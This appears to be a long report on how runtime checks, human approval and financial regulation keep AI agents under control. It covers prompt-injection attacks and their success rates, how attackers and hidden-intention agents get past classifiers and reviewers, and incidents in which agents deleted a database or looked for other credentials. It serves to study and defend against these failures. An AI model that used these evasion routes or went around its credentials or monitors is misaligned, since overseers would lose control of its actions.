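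For example, suppose an agent reads an outsider's setup guide and installs a "hook", a script that runs whenever someone records a new version of the code. Many legitimate projects use hooks, so the policy can't classify this one as safe or harmful. Kairos holds the change and lets the agent continue. When the agent records a version, the hook runs and tries to send the user's private key to a stranger. The policy blocks the request, and a second model, given this evidence, discards the hook. Unlike Cordon, which judges everything at the end of the task, Kairos decides the clear cases immediately.

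The main test, AgentDojo, has 97 ordinary tasks and 629 cases in which an attacker has planted instructions in something the agent reads. With GPT-4.1 as the agent, the results were:

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| Fixed policy that refuses every unclear action | About the same as full Kairos | 42.7% |
| Full Kairos, with a model judging the unclear actions | 2.7% | 85.1% |

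The fixed policy provided nearly all the security, but on its own it halved useful work. The second model restored that work and wrongly refused only one action in the ordinary runs. Kairos added about two milliseconds per file operation and one per network request. Calls to the second model increased the amount of text the models processed by 18%.

Holding actions disrupts tasks more when later steps depend on those actions. In a test with open-ended tasks, agents under attack completed 37% of the users' tasks with Kairos and 56% without it, although Kairos reduced successful attacks from 38% to 2%. In a third test, attackers who rewrote their instructions to get past Kairos succeeded in 8.8% of cases. Hempel and colleagues ran each configuration once, and the tests used simulated tools, so they did not expose the virtual machine itself to the attacks.

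Checking where a value came from would not prevent the double payment of invoice 1047. The supplier's account and the amount both come from the company's own records, so the policy would probably release the second payment too. Preventing the duplicate still requires an idempotency key.

### Models that judge other models' actions

Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FINHARNESS*, address attacks that look harmless at each step. Before every tool call, their software scores the risk of the user's requests so far and the risk of the call itself, and keeps the higher score, $s_t$. A cheap model normally judges the call. If the last five scores satisfy

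$$s_{t-4} + s_{t-3} + s_{t-2} + s_{t-1} + s_t > 1,$$

a stronger model judges it instead. In one case, a customer asks for finance on a dubious 20-million-yuan invoice for "Technical Consulting Services". Each step scores 0.22. Four steps add up to 0.88, but the fifth brings the total to 1.10. The software also gives the agent a list of the warning signs it has found, and in this case the agent refers the request to a person.

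The researchers used 107 attacks and 107 legitimate requests from FinVault, with GPT-4o-mini as the agent:

| Check | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate requests approved |
|---|---|---|
| Written safety instructions only | 38.3% | 41.1% |
| Stronger model judges every call | 17.8% | 36.4% |
| FinHarness | 15.0% | 39.3% |
| FinHarness, with the stronger model at every call | 8.4% | 37.4% |
| Adapted version of InferAct, an earlier check | 0.9% | 8.4% |

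InferAct had the lowest attack rate, but it let the agent approve only 9 of the 107 legitimate requests. The agent approved fewer than half of them even without an added check, so the usefulness that FinHarness preserved was already low. FinHarness's advantage over having the stronger model judge every call is too small to be reliable with this number of cases, but it costs less because it called the stronger model 138 times instead of 646. Jia and colleagues count these calls but do not report the delay in seconds.

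When the stronger model judged each call before it ran instead of after, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 38.3% to 17.8%. Judging afterwards did no better than written instructions alone. On a larger set of 856 attacks, forged documents succeeded 7% of the time against FinHarness and 32% against a cheap judge at every step. Direct injected commands succeeded more often against FinHarness, at 25% compared with 8%, but there were only 24 of them.

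Programming agents provide larger samples. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a setting in which a second model, the classifier, replaces most requests for the user's approval. The agent can read files and edit those in its project without going through the classifier, which checks riskier actions, such as shell commands and calls to outside services. The classifier first makes a quick decision, then reasons at more length about any action it flagged. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, which might sway its decision, or the tools' results, which might contain planted instructions.

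The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff. It missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had allowed, though with so few actions the true rate could easily be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For instance, a user who says "clean up" a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to overwrite the project's history.

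Codex has a similar reviewer. In the snapshot from Trębacz and colleagues, it approved 713 of the 720 actions that would have left the restricted area. After the seven denials, the agent found a safer way to continue four times and asked the user three times. In tests, the reviewer stopped 90.3% of invented cases in which agents exceeded their instructions. Nobody has reported how many of the 713 approvals were mistakes.

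Checks have much more trouble with ambiguous instructions. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code's auto mode on tasks such as cancelling jobs and cleaning up old files, with instructions that left the target or scope unclear. According to Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, auto mode let through 81% of the unauthorised actions and blocked 20% of the authorised ones. It missed even more when an action affected a single object, which suggests that it responds more to how much an action affects than to whether the user permitted it.

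Of the 253 actions in that test, 93 reached their goal by editing files inside the project, so the classifier never checked them. Excluding those edits, the miss rate was still 70%. The cases were deliberately ambiguous, so this figure does not contradict Anthropic's 17%. Since the test in April, Anthropic has also given the classifier more information about the systems it protects.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test by the company Trajectory Labs in which none of 720 attempts to plant instructions succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. The software developer Willison (2026) would like more independent confirmation of this result. Without auto mode, Anthropic's latest models followed the planted instructions in only 0.09% of the attacks on average, so the test is stronger evidence of the models' own resistance than of the check's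 effectiveness.

### Ten harmful actions in 10,000

A check can have a high catch rate and still raise mostly false alarms. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful. A check catches 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly stops 2% of the harmless ones:

| | Stopped | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Harmless | About 200 | About 9,790 | 9,990 |
| Total | About 209 | About 9,791 | 10,000 |

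Only 9 of the 209 stopped actions are harmful, or about one in 23. In general, if a share $b$ of actions is harmful, the check catches a share $c$ of those and stops a share $f$ of the harmless ones, then the share of stopped actions that are harmful is

$$\frac{bc}{bc + (1-b)f}.$$

When $b$ is small, reducing false alarms improves this share much more than catching the last few harmful actions does. If the measured rates of Anthropic's two-step classifier applied to these 10,000 actions, its quick decision alone would catch about nine harmful actions and stop 850 harmless ones. Adding the longer reasoning would reduce the harmless actions stopped to 40, but the classifier would catch only about eight harmful ones.

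Whether the extra miss matters depends on the harm it causes. Avoiding 810 interruptions is worth losing one test file, but not a customer database. A company could use the stricter setting for live systems and the more permissive one elsewhere.

### Approval by habit

The 209 stopped actions still need a decision. A person who finds that 22 of every 23 requests are harmless may start approving them without reading them, which engineers call approval fatigue. If no check filters the requests first, only one in 1,000 is harmful, and the habit forms more easily.

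Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission requests. Most requests are probably safe, so this rate alone does not prove carelessness. To measure how closely people read the requests, the company paid 1,053 professional testers to work on a coding task and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. Claude Code's auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

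Testers also became less attentive as requests accumulated, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after at least 50 requests. They were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so people responsible for a live database may do better. Those low stakes are less likely to explain the drop within a session, because it compares testers in the same situation.

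Combining the two sets of numbers shows how habitual approval can weaken a check. If a check catches nine of every ten harmful actions but refers them to people who refuse only 13.6% of them, those people will refuse about one and let eight go ahead. The whole system then stops only about one harmful action in ten. People might read 209 requests more carefully than 10,000, but a second reviewer doesn't necessarily add protection.

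People tired of interruptions also remove the checks. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have turned off approvals altogether or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with approvals off. Many users have permanently allowed any command that starts Python, which in practice allows almost anything. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizeable minority of OpenAI staff had done the same.

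Users scrutinise larger decisions more closely. They reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A plan gives them enough context to object, and there are far fewer plans than commands. A manager overseeing a payments agent might therefore provide a more effective check by reviewing the day's list of suppliers and totals than by approving each payment separately.

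### Starting with a small share of the system

A staged rollout exposes a few servers or customers to a change before everyone else. It doesn't require anyone to predict the fault, but it does let some harm happen. Suppose a new setting breaks one checkout in 1,000, and five of the company's 400 servers receive it first. If those five handle 3,000 checkouts in an hour, the chance of at least one failure is

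$$1 - 0.999^{3000} \approx 95\%.$$

On average there would be three failures, compared with 240 if all 400 servers had received the setting. But the company still has to notice three failures among the usual ones, and some faults take longer than an hour to appear. The payment service whose cache grows without limit, for example, might run normally for most of a day.

Acting in stages gives early warning only if the first group does the same work as the rest. Knight Capital installed its new code in stages, but the flagged orders reached all eight servers on the same morning, so the earlier stages gave no warning. An agent with 300 invoices to pay could pay three first and wait for the bank's confirmation. This would probably reveal a currency code the agent had misread for the whole batch, but not a mistake on a single later invoice.

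None of the experiments with FinHarness, POLAR, Kairos or AgentSpec included a staged rollout. The case for using one with agents comes from ordinary software engineering and the arithmetic above. Staged rollouts may be less reliable with agents, because the model may write a slightly different change for the second group than the one tested on the first. Saving the exact change and reusing it would avoid this.

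### Fixed rules or a model's judgement

Supporters of fixed rules value them because they are predictable. A $5,000 limit stops a $5,001 payment however persuasive the invoice is, and an engineer can test the limit in advance. Fokou (2026), in *PARALLAX*, argues that safety instructions inside a model cannot provide this kind of protection, because the model processes them the same way as an attacker's text. If the attacker takes control of the model, the instructions stop working too. Using a separate model as a judge reduces this risk, but that model can also be wrong or misled. Trębacz and colleagues found commands that misled Codex's reviewer, and they do not expect this kind of check to provide firm guarantees.

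The opposing argument is that fixed rules can't represent what people mean. A request to "cancel my job" authorises deleting one job but not another, and the two commands may differ only in a number. Rules broad enough to block every bad deletion would also block much of the agent's useful work, as happened when Kairos ran with its policy alone. Supporters of rules can answer that a company doesn't need a rule for everything, because rules on large payments and live databases would cover much of the possible damage even if they applied to few of the agent's actions.

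Designers increasingly combine the two approaches. In Kairos, the model decides only on actions that the policy leaves open and can never release one that a rule forbids, so deceiving the model can do only limited damage. This protection depends on someone writing the right prohibitions, though, and the researchers left them out of their tests to avoid blocking the known attacks by design. Claude Code's auto mode similarly has a category of actions that its classifier should never approve, such as sending secrets outside the company. Because a model enforces this prohibition, it is less dependable than a rule in ordinary software.

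Fokou orders the checks from most to least predictable. Fixed rules decide most cases, a small classifier handles some of the rest, and a language model judges what remains. The agent's process cannot execute anything or alter the checks. To test this design, Fokou sent 280 harmful tool calls directly to the checks, as if an attacker already controlled the agent. The standard configuration blocked 98.9% of the harmful calls and none of the harmless ones in the test. As with Cordon, the same person designed the system and the attacks, so other people's attacks might succeed more often.

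Neither approach catches an agent that does harm with actions it is allowed to take. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model hiding its intentions could make harmless-looking requests or act inside the restricted area, where their reviewer doesn't check its actions. A mistake can pass for the same reason. A payment of $480 on a $450 invoice is within the agent's limit, goes to the right supplier and matches the clerk's request, so the software can catch the error only by comparing the payment with the invoice.

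### Months of live use

In most of these experiments, each run lasts minutes or hours and starts from a clean state. In live use, people add exceptions, tools change and the list of permitted suppliers grows. POLAR's list of undo actions, for example, would become unsafe if a hotel stopped accepting cancellations and nobody updated the list. Anthropic found that the share of users with their own rules for allowing shell commands had reached 49.5% in June 2026 and was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks, a gradual loosening that a test on the first day would miss.

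Anthropic's review of Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 is the closest thing to a long live test. The company's safety system had flagged these sessions, and a model then graded the harm in each. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting records from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own settings, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The sample excludes harm that the safety system did not flag, and Anthropic sells the product it was reviewing.

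Auto mode has since become the default for Claude Code in the terminal on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). That will produce much more data on auto mode, but less on manual approval to compare it with, because fewer people will use it. A company could make a fairer comparison by randomly assigning similar teams to different checks for several months and auditing a sample of the actions that each check allowed. The audit is needed because a missed harmful action looks like any other approved one. At the rates in the worked example, about 9,800 approvals would include one such action, so an auditor who read 1,000 of them at random would have about a 10% chance of finding it.

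Even a large study of programming agents would not show whether these checks work in financial systems. Programmers often discover a bad change because the software stops working, but a supplier who is overpaid may say nothing. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure. The testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands, which suggests that such a review will work only if reviewers have few decisions to make and enough time for each one.

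## Deployed agents: usage data and surveys

In experiments, researchers choose the situations agents face. Companies that sell language models can see more of what agents do in ordinary use, because every tool call a model writes passes through the seller's computers.

### A million tool calls

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzed a random sample of 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents had made through the company's public API. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or an approval requirement. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

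Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading customers' data, so Claude classified each call from the developer's instructions and the conversation up to that point. The researchers checked its judgements against internal data where they could. Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes found involvement where there was none, such as when an agent was moderating a message written by a person. Anthropic therefore treats its figures for human involvement as upper bounds. Even when a call is correctly labelled as having human involvement, a person may not have approved that call. Anthropic also acknowledges that some customers may review an agent's work later, where Anthropic cannot see it.

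The 0.8% is the irreversible share of all tool calls, including those that only read. If, hypothetically, one call in ten changed something, 8% of the changes would be irreversible. At the 0.8% rate, an agent that made 50 calls per task would average 0.4 irreversible actions per task. Waghmare and Sufi rated tools instead of calls, and labelled as irreversible more than half of the tools that can change something. Both results can be right if agents seldom use the irreversible tools.

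Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, and finance made up a few percent at most, so the overall shares mainly describe programming agents. Anthropic also can't see what happened after a call. In one group of calls, agents were trading cryptocurrency with little human direction, but the company can't tell whether the trades took place. It believes many of the riskiest calls were security tests.

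People were less often involved in harder work. Claude found human involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Data from Claude Code, where Anthropic can follow whole sessions, suggest that users also loosen their control with experience. New users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40%. The experienced users interrupted more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

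Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when needed. That can work for code, which a programmer can test before release. This oversight protects a live system only if the person can step in before the agent commits an action, and the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds.

Claude Code also stops by itself, and on complex tasks it asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it. About 12% of its stops were requests for missing credentials or access. The PocketOS agent also had a credential problem, but it looked for another token instead. The logs don't show how often Claude Code should have asked but carried on.

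### Limits that developers set

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 306 people who build agents and analysed the responses of the 86 whose systems were in live use or a pilot. It also drew on interviews with 20 teams. In the survey, 68% of the deployed agents took at most 10 steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. Only 60 people answered this question, so the 68% has a margin of sampling error of about 12 percentage points.

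The interviews describe how teams restrict what an agent can do in those steps. One team's agent investigates faults in live systems with read-only access and writes bug reports for engineers, who make any changes. Three teams let agents write changes but first test those changes against fixed rules in a sandbox. Some agents can reach a live system only through a layer of software that offers a few operations and hides the rest, which is close to Clark and Wilson's idea of permitted procedures. In 16 of the 20 cases, developers also set the sequence of tasks in advance. The only team that let its agent explore freely confined it to a sandbox.

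Another team gives its agent the same permissions as the user it works for. This stops a junior clerk from using the agent to reach a manager's accounts, but AWS had the same arrangement with Kiro, which inherited an engineer's broad permissions. Similarly, a limit of five steps reduces how far a mistaken belief can spread before someone checks, but an agent can still delete a database in one step.

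These findings probably describe careful teams better than typical ones. Pan and colleagues recruited through professional networks and events for agent developers, and looked for successful deployments. A company that had shut down its agent after an accident would have had little reason to take part. The researchers advise against treating the percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. They finished collecting data in November 2025, and agents have probably gained more freedom since. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions in a Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025.

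Developers may not know their agents' error rates either. Fifteen of the 20 teams evaluated their agents without a fixed set of test tasks, relying on user feedback, monitoring and comparisons between versions. One team, whose agent helps clinicians obtain insurance approval, learns of some mistakes only when a claim loses money or a patient's approval is delayed.

### Adoption in finance

*The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026) includes survey responses from 352 financial firms, collected between October 2025 and January 2026. 52% were actively adopting agents, with 29% running pilots and 23% at the more mature stages that the survey calls "scaling" and "transforming". The adoption rate was 57% among fintechs (newer technology-based firms) and 45% among traditional institutions.

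Each company counts once, whatever its size. Fintechs make up 58% of the sample, 129 of the companies have 50 employees or fewer, and only 19 have more than 50,000. The 52% is therefore a poor guide to how much money agents handle. Participation was also voluntary, and companies described their own progress. Suppose that companies with agents were twice as likely to respond as those without. If $p$ is the true share with agents, the survey would find

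$$\frac{2p}{2p + (1-p)} = 0.52,$$

which gives a true share of about 35%. Nobody knows the real difference in response rates, but a modest one could move the headline figure a long way.

Adoption figures also give little indication of how much authority agents have. A pilot in which an agent sorts customer emails counts the same as one in which it pays claims. Most of the common uses of AI in the survey are internal, such as automating processes, displaying data and writing software. Reuters (2026) quoted the adoption figures in its story on *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation report from the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities. The report does not cite the survey, but it notes that there is little evidence of generative AI trading fully on its own.

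### The bank whose agent writes fraud rules

One of the Financial Stability Board's case studies concerns a large bank that uses an agent to combat fraud. The bank's existing systems monitor more than 80 million signals a day, including card payments and activity in its app. The agent looks for new suspicious patterns, assesses how serious they are and drafts rules to detect them. The bank's fraud analysts review and approve every rule before it takes effect. The agent has helped write or update three quarters of the bank's card fraud rules. According to the board, it also helped reduce fraud losses by over 20% between the first half of the 2025 financial year and the same half of 2026.

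The comparison has no control group, so it can't show how much the agent contributed. The board does not name the bank, but the details match Commonwealth Bank of Australia's *CommBank develops AI agent that spots new fraud and helps build defences* (2026), a press release that makes the weaker claim that the bank's fraud detection technology as a whole "played a role" in the fall. Two months earlier, the bank's *CommBank releases Australian-first report outlining how it is adopting AI* (2026) attributed the same fall to AI methods in general and did not mention the agent.

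Losses were also falling before this. Commonwealth Bank had told investors that customers' fraud and scam losses were down by more than 70% over two years, an average of about 45% a year. That figure includes scams, so it is not directly comparable with the 20%, but it makes a further fall less surprising. The bank also spent over A$900 million in the 2025 financial year to protect against fraud, scams and other financial crime. To isolate the agent's effect, the bank could have applied the new rules to a random half of its cards for a few months and compared losses between the halves.

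Such a trial should also count the legitimate payments that the rules stop. The bank processes more than 20 million payments a day, so a bad rule that blocked one in a thousand would stop more than 20,000 a day, even though fraud losses might still fall. It would also help to know how many of the agent's drafts the analysts reject. A high number would suggest that the results depend heavily on the analysts' review, while a number near zero could mean either good drafts or inattentive reviewers.

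These results are evidence for a cautious arrangement in which the agent proposes rule changes and a person commits them. They would not carry over to an agent that changed the rules by itself. The board's choice of case studies also matters, because it includes one about a bank that postponed a trading model after disappointing tests but none about an agent that did damage in live use.

### Agents that repair clouds and networks

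Operators of cloud systems report more autonomy. Microsoft (2026) reports that its Azure SRE Agent, which investigates and repairs faults, runs on over 3,000 internal services. The agent has handled over 1.5 million incidents and, by the company's count, resolved "up to 50%" of them without human help. That is a maximum, so the average could be much lower. Some of the resolved incidents might be false alarms that the agent closed without changing anything.

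The product's default setting is stricter. In October 2025, Microsoft stated that the agent changes a customer's cloud resources only with explicit human approval, unless the customer alters that default. In March 2026, Microsoft reported 35,000 incidents mitigated and 20,000 hours of engineers' time saved each month. These figures cover only successes, so an operator deciding whether to remove the approval step would also want to know how many incidents the agent made worse.

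*Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026) comes closer to answering that. It describes an agent that repairs routers, switches and other equipment in a cloud network with millions of customers. For well-understood kinds of fault, the agent resolves over 90% of incidents without human help, in minutes instead of hours. It makes unnecessary repairs in less than 5% of cases, and none of these repairs visibly affected customers.

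How much reassurance that zero provides depends on the number of cases. If $n$ independent cases contain no harmful one, the highest harm rate $p$ that is still reasonably compatible with the record satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If 300 needless repairs cause no visible harm, the true rate of such harm could still be as high as 1%, whereas after 30,000 it would probably be below 0.01%. Agents can also make other errors, such as responding to a real fault with the wrong repair or removing a spare connection that customers will miss only when the main one fails.

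Another operator's figure is less favourable. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of published research, lists 7.1% "agent-induced errors" for an agent called DualLane after more than a year in production, and 96.5% accuracy in offline tests. The 7.1% could be a share of plans, of incidents or of all errors. DualLane's operator may also count errors more honestly than others do, so it would be unfair to rank the agent below one whose operator publishes no error figure. According to the review, every production report it found came from the operator that built the agent, and nobody has independently replicated the results.

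*OpsAgent* (2025) describes an agent at Lenovo that diagnoses incidents, with an engineer involved before any repair is made. In 53 days it handled 10,492 incidents and identified the cause correctly in 84% of them, judged by repairs that engineers had confirmed. The other 16% amount to about 1,670 incidents, or more than 30 a day. With an engineer involved, a wrong diagnosis mostly wastes time. An agent that acted on every diagnosis could have made about 30 misdirected repairs a day, though some might have been harmless.

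None of these figures measures the share of actions taken without approval. Microsoft and the network operator count incidents, and one incident may take a single command to repair or twenty. Operators also choose which faults to give the agent, so a 90% resolution rate on familiar faults does not predict how it would handle an unfamiliar one. In their survey of service operations, Zhao and colleagues still consider Narya the strongest comparison for systems that make repairs. Narya is a conventional prediction system that takes limited preventive steps, and its operator measured the outcome over fifteen months in production.

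### Harmful changes per thousand

The most useful number for deciding how much authority to give an agent would be its rate of harmful changes, calculated separately for each type of change. If an agent makes $n_k$ changes of type $k$, and $h_k$ of them cause harm, the rate per thousand is

$$R_k = 1000 \times \frac{h_k}{n_k}.$$

Separate rates are necessary because common, safe changes can hide rare, dangerous ones. In this invented example, the overall rate looks tolerable, but one deletion in twenty does harm:

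| Type of change | Changes | Harmful | Harmful per thousand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusting a setting | 9,900 | 10 | 1.0 |
| Deleting data | 100 | 5 | 50 |
| All changes | 10,000 | 15 | 1.5 |

None of the companies or researchers described here publishes this rate. The network operator's figure of less than 5% is the closest, but it covers one kind of error and does not separate the types of repair. Anthropic's review of Claude Code sessions measured serious harm, but it did so per session and only among sessions that its safety system had flagged.

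Data on agents' actions and their results is split between companies. A model seller can count tool calls but can't see whether a supplier received the right amount. The customer can see that in its ledger but may not have labelled which entries came from an agent, which is one practical reason to give each agent its own login. A payments company could combine both kinds of data by randomly sampling its agents' payments and checking each against its invoice. It should do this after refunds and complaints have come in, because a same-day audit would miss harm that appears later.

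An auditor would also have to check about 3,000 payments and find no harmful ones before concluding that the rate of harmful payments was probably below one per thousand, by the same arithmetic as for the network repairs. The company would then need its human clerks' rate for comparison. An agent that made two harmful payments per thousand would be an improvement if the clerks averaged five per thousand, but the company would have reason to restrict it if they averaged one in ten thousand.

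## What regulators and security agencies ask for

Regulators and security agencies have had to decide what to ask of AI agents without knowing how often agents make harmful changes, because no operator publishes that figure. Their documents show what experts consider acceptable, but they are not evidence that a control works. Some of these documents are binding rules, and the SEC can penalise a broker that breaks one, as it did Knight Capital. Others are advice, and ignoring it is not in itself illegal. Most of the binding rules are older than AI agents and cover any software that does a certain job. Nearly everything officials have written specifically about agents is advice.

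### Limits on trading programs

In the United States, SEC Rule 15c3-5, adopted in 2010, applies to brokers that trade directly on an exchange or let customers trade through their connection. The broker's software must check every order before it reaches the market and reject any that would take a customer, or the broker itself, past a preset credit or capital limit. It must also reject orders that have an implausible price or size or look like duplicates.

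If $E$ is the exposure a customer has already built up, $v$ the value of the new order and $L$ the limit, the broker accepts the order only if

$$E + v \le L.$$

A customer with a $2 million limit and $1.9 million of exposure can send an $80,000 order but not a $150,000 one. The software has to check the limit and update the exposure $E$ in one step. Otherwise two $80,000 orders could both pass a check against the same $1.9 million, which is a failure of isolation.

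With narrow exceptions, the broker must keep these checks under its direct and exclusive control, and its chief executive must certify them every year. A customer's trading agent therefore can't override a limit. But the SEC lets the broker decide how large the limits are, and the rule protects the broker and the market more than the customer, whose savings an agent could lose without exceeding the credit limit.

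The European Union's rules under MiFID II, its main law on financial markets, apply to investment firms whose programs decide details of an order, such as its timing or price, with little or no human involvement. This includes trading agents as well as conventional programs. A firm must test an algorithm away from the live market, then introduce it under preset limits, such as a limit on the value of its orders. The firm's software must also count how many times a strategy has run and, after a set number, switch it off until a designated member of staff turns it on again.

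The firm must also have "kill functionality", the ability to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every exchange it uses. To cancel selectively, it has to know which algorithm, trader or client each order came from. Cancelling orders does not reverse completed trades, so a firm that has bought a million shares by mistake still owns them and has to sell them at whatever price it can get.

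The same EU rules limit one part of the detection delay by requiring monitoring software to alert staff within five seconds of a problem. Knight's router would have made about 7,400 trades in that time. The rules do not specify how quickly staff must then act.

American exchanges also halt the whole market after a steep fall. Trading in all shares stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index drops 7% below the previous day's close, and again if the drop reaches 13%, though neither halt applies late in the afternoon. A 20% drop ends trading for the day. Regulators and exchanges created these halts after the 1987 crash, and falling prices triggered them four times in March 2020.

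A market-wide halt works without anyone identifying the cause of a crash or the programs responsible, so it could interrupt a fall caused by thousands of agents that each stay within their own limits. However, it responds only to the index, and the crash that Wang and Saxena simulated in a single share would barely have moved the S&P 500.

### How much disruption a firm may allow

British financial regulators use a different kind of limit, called an impact tolerance. Banks, insurers, payment companies and some other firms identify their important business services, such as letting customers make payments. For each one, the firm's board sets the longest disruption that would not cause intolerable harm to customers or the financial system. The firm can add other measures, such as the number of customers affected. Since March 2025, firms have had to be able to stay within these tolerances in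 severe but plausible circumstances. They must test this and keep a written assessment that supervisors can inspect.

The firm has to assume that the disruption happens, however unlikely it seems. This makes impact tolerance a useful model for agents, because a company can set a limit before it knows the agent's error rate. Suppose an agent sends $r$ payments an hour, worth $v$ dollars on average, and the company needs $d$ hours to notice a fault and stop the agent. If the company can tolerate $T$ dollars of wrong payments, it needs

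$$r \times v \times d \le T.$$

At 60 payments an hour averaging $500, the agent could send up to $30,000 an hour to the wrong places. A tolerance of $60,000 therefore gives the company at least two hours to notice and stop it. If the company checks its payments only at night, it has to slow the agent down, limit the amounts or accept a larger loss.

Firms set their own impact tolerance $T$ and could choose a generous value, although supervisors can challenge it. A tolerance measured only in hours would also not cover a ledger that stays online all day with the wrong balances.

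The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to most financial firms since January 2025. It covers their computer systems in general and has no separate standard for agents. Firms must record, test, approve and verify changes to their systems. When they restore data from backups, they must use systems that are physically and logically separate from the original system. Following this rule would have protected PocketOS's ordinary backups. DORA also lets EU authorities oversee the technology suppliers that financial firms depend on most, including Amazon's cloud business.

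A firm must report a major incident to its regulator within four hours of classifying it as major, and within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. The criteria for "major" include more than two hours of downtime in a critical service and costs above €100,000, and an incident normally has to meet more than one of them. These thresholds determine what a firm must report and do not limit how much harm it may cause. Many of the mistakes an agent might make will not meet the criteria; a wrong exchange rate on a few hundred invoices, for example, could stay below every threshold.

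### The Financial Stability Board's guidance

The most prominent financial guidance on agents comes from the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which published a draft in June 2026 and the final version on October 15. The guidance contains 12 voluntary practices. According to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026), four concern a firm's overall governance and eight cover the selection, testing and use of particular AI systems. The FSB cannot bind firms, and it describes the practices as a flexible framework that smaller firms can adapt.

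The June draft lists six forms of human oversight. The examples here are invented:

| Form | What people do | Example for an agent that pays invoices |
|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | Approve every decision | A clerk approves each payment |
| AI in the loop | Respond to alerts from an AI monitor | A clerk checks payments that a second model flags |
| Human on the loop | Step in periodically or when necessary | A clerk handles invoices the agent is unsure about |
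| Human in command | Decide how much autonomy the AI has | The finance director restricts the agent to existing suppliers |
| Kill switch | Stop or restrict the AI | A manager suspends payments after finding a duplicate |
| Contestability | Hear appeals from people the AI affects | A supplier disputes a rejected invoice |

The FSB intends "human in command" for highly autonomous systems such as agents, so it does not expect a person to approve every action. For agents that handle money, its draft suggests approval by one or two people for transactions "above a certain value", but gives no figure. It also suggests denying agents access to payment systems, so that a person has to carry out the payment. Under the draft, each agent should have its own identifier, and the firm should watch for agents that open more customer records than their task requires.

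Under the draft, firms should also investigate staff who consistently approve an agent's recommendations without changing them, since they may be approving out of habit. A high approval rate could also mean the agent is usually right. To tell the difference, a firm could occasionally insert a request that staff should refuse, as Anthropic did with its paid testers.

The final version is stricter about agents. Reuters' *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026) reports that the FSB now wants closer oversight of higher-risk uses and wants firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask for approval. The draft mentioned approval for high-risk actions only as one item in a long list of things firms might do. The FSB said it strengthened this part because of responses to the draft, financial firms' growing interest in agents, and the distinct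 risks and controls that agents involve.

An approval trigger based on risk can be more useful than one based only on value. For example, a $4,000 rent payment that a company makes every month is probably safer than a $400 payment to a supplier whose bank details changed yesterday, but a rule that stops payments above $1,000 would hold the rent and let the supplier payment through. The company could instead require approval for new bank details, unusual amounts and payments it could not recover.

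The FSB also dropped the draft's idea of adapting human resources processes to agents and treating them as "synthetic employees". In the final guidance, it instead warns firms that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. Some staff controls also work for agents, such as individual logins and spending limits. Others depend on human responses that agents lack, such as fear of dismissal.

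Regulators have doubts about relying on human approval. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, May 2026) reported that executives at the Bank of England and the FSB thought it more important for firms to retain overall accountability. Approval and accountability are compatible, since an accountable manager has a reason to pay for good controls. But accountability mostly takes effect after the damage is done. It would not have stopped the PocketOS deletion, whereas an approval gate could have.

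In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) applies existing duties to agents. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) describes guidance from November under which firms and their senior managers remain responsible for an AI system even if another company built it. Firms should be able to show that they understand how much autonomy the system has and how they would control it in real time and under stress. They must also comply with the Consumer Duty, which is binding and requires them to avoid causing foreseeable harm. A firm that ignored the guidance on agents might therefore break a binding rule.

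The FCA also addresses agents that act for customers. When a customer's agent sends a bank a payment instruction, the bank has to work out what the customer authorised and who bears the loss if the instruction is wrong. The FCA asks firms to consider whether to accept such payments at all.

### What the cyber agencies advise

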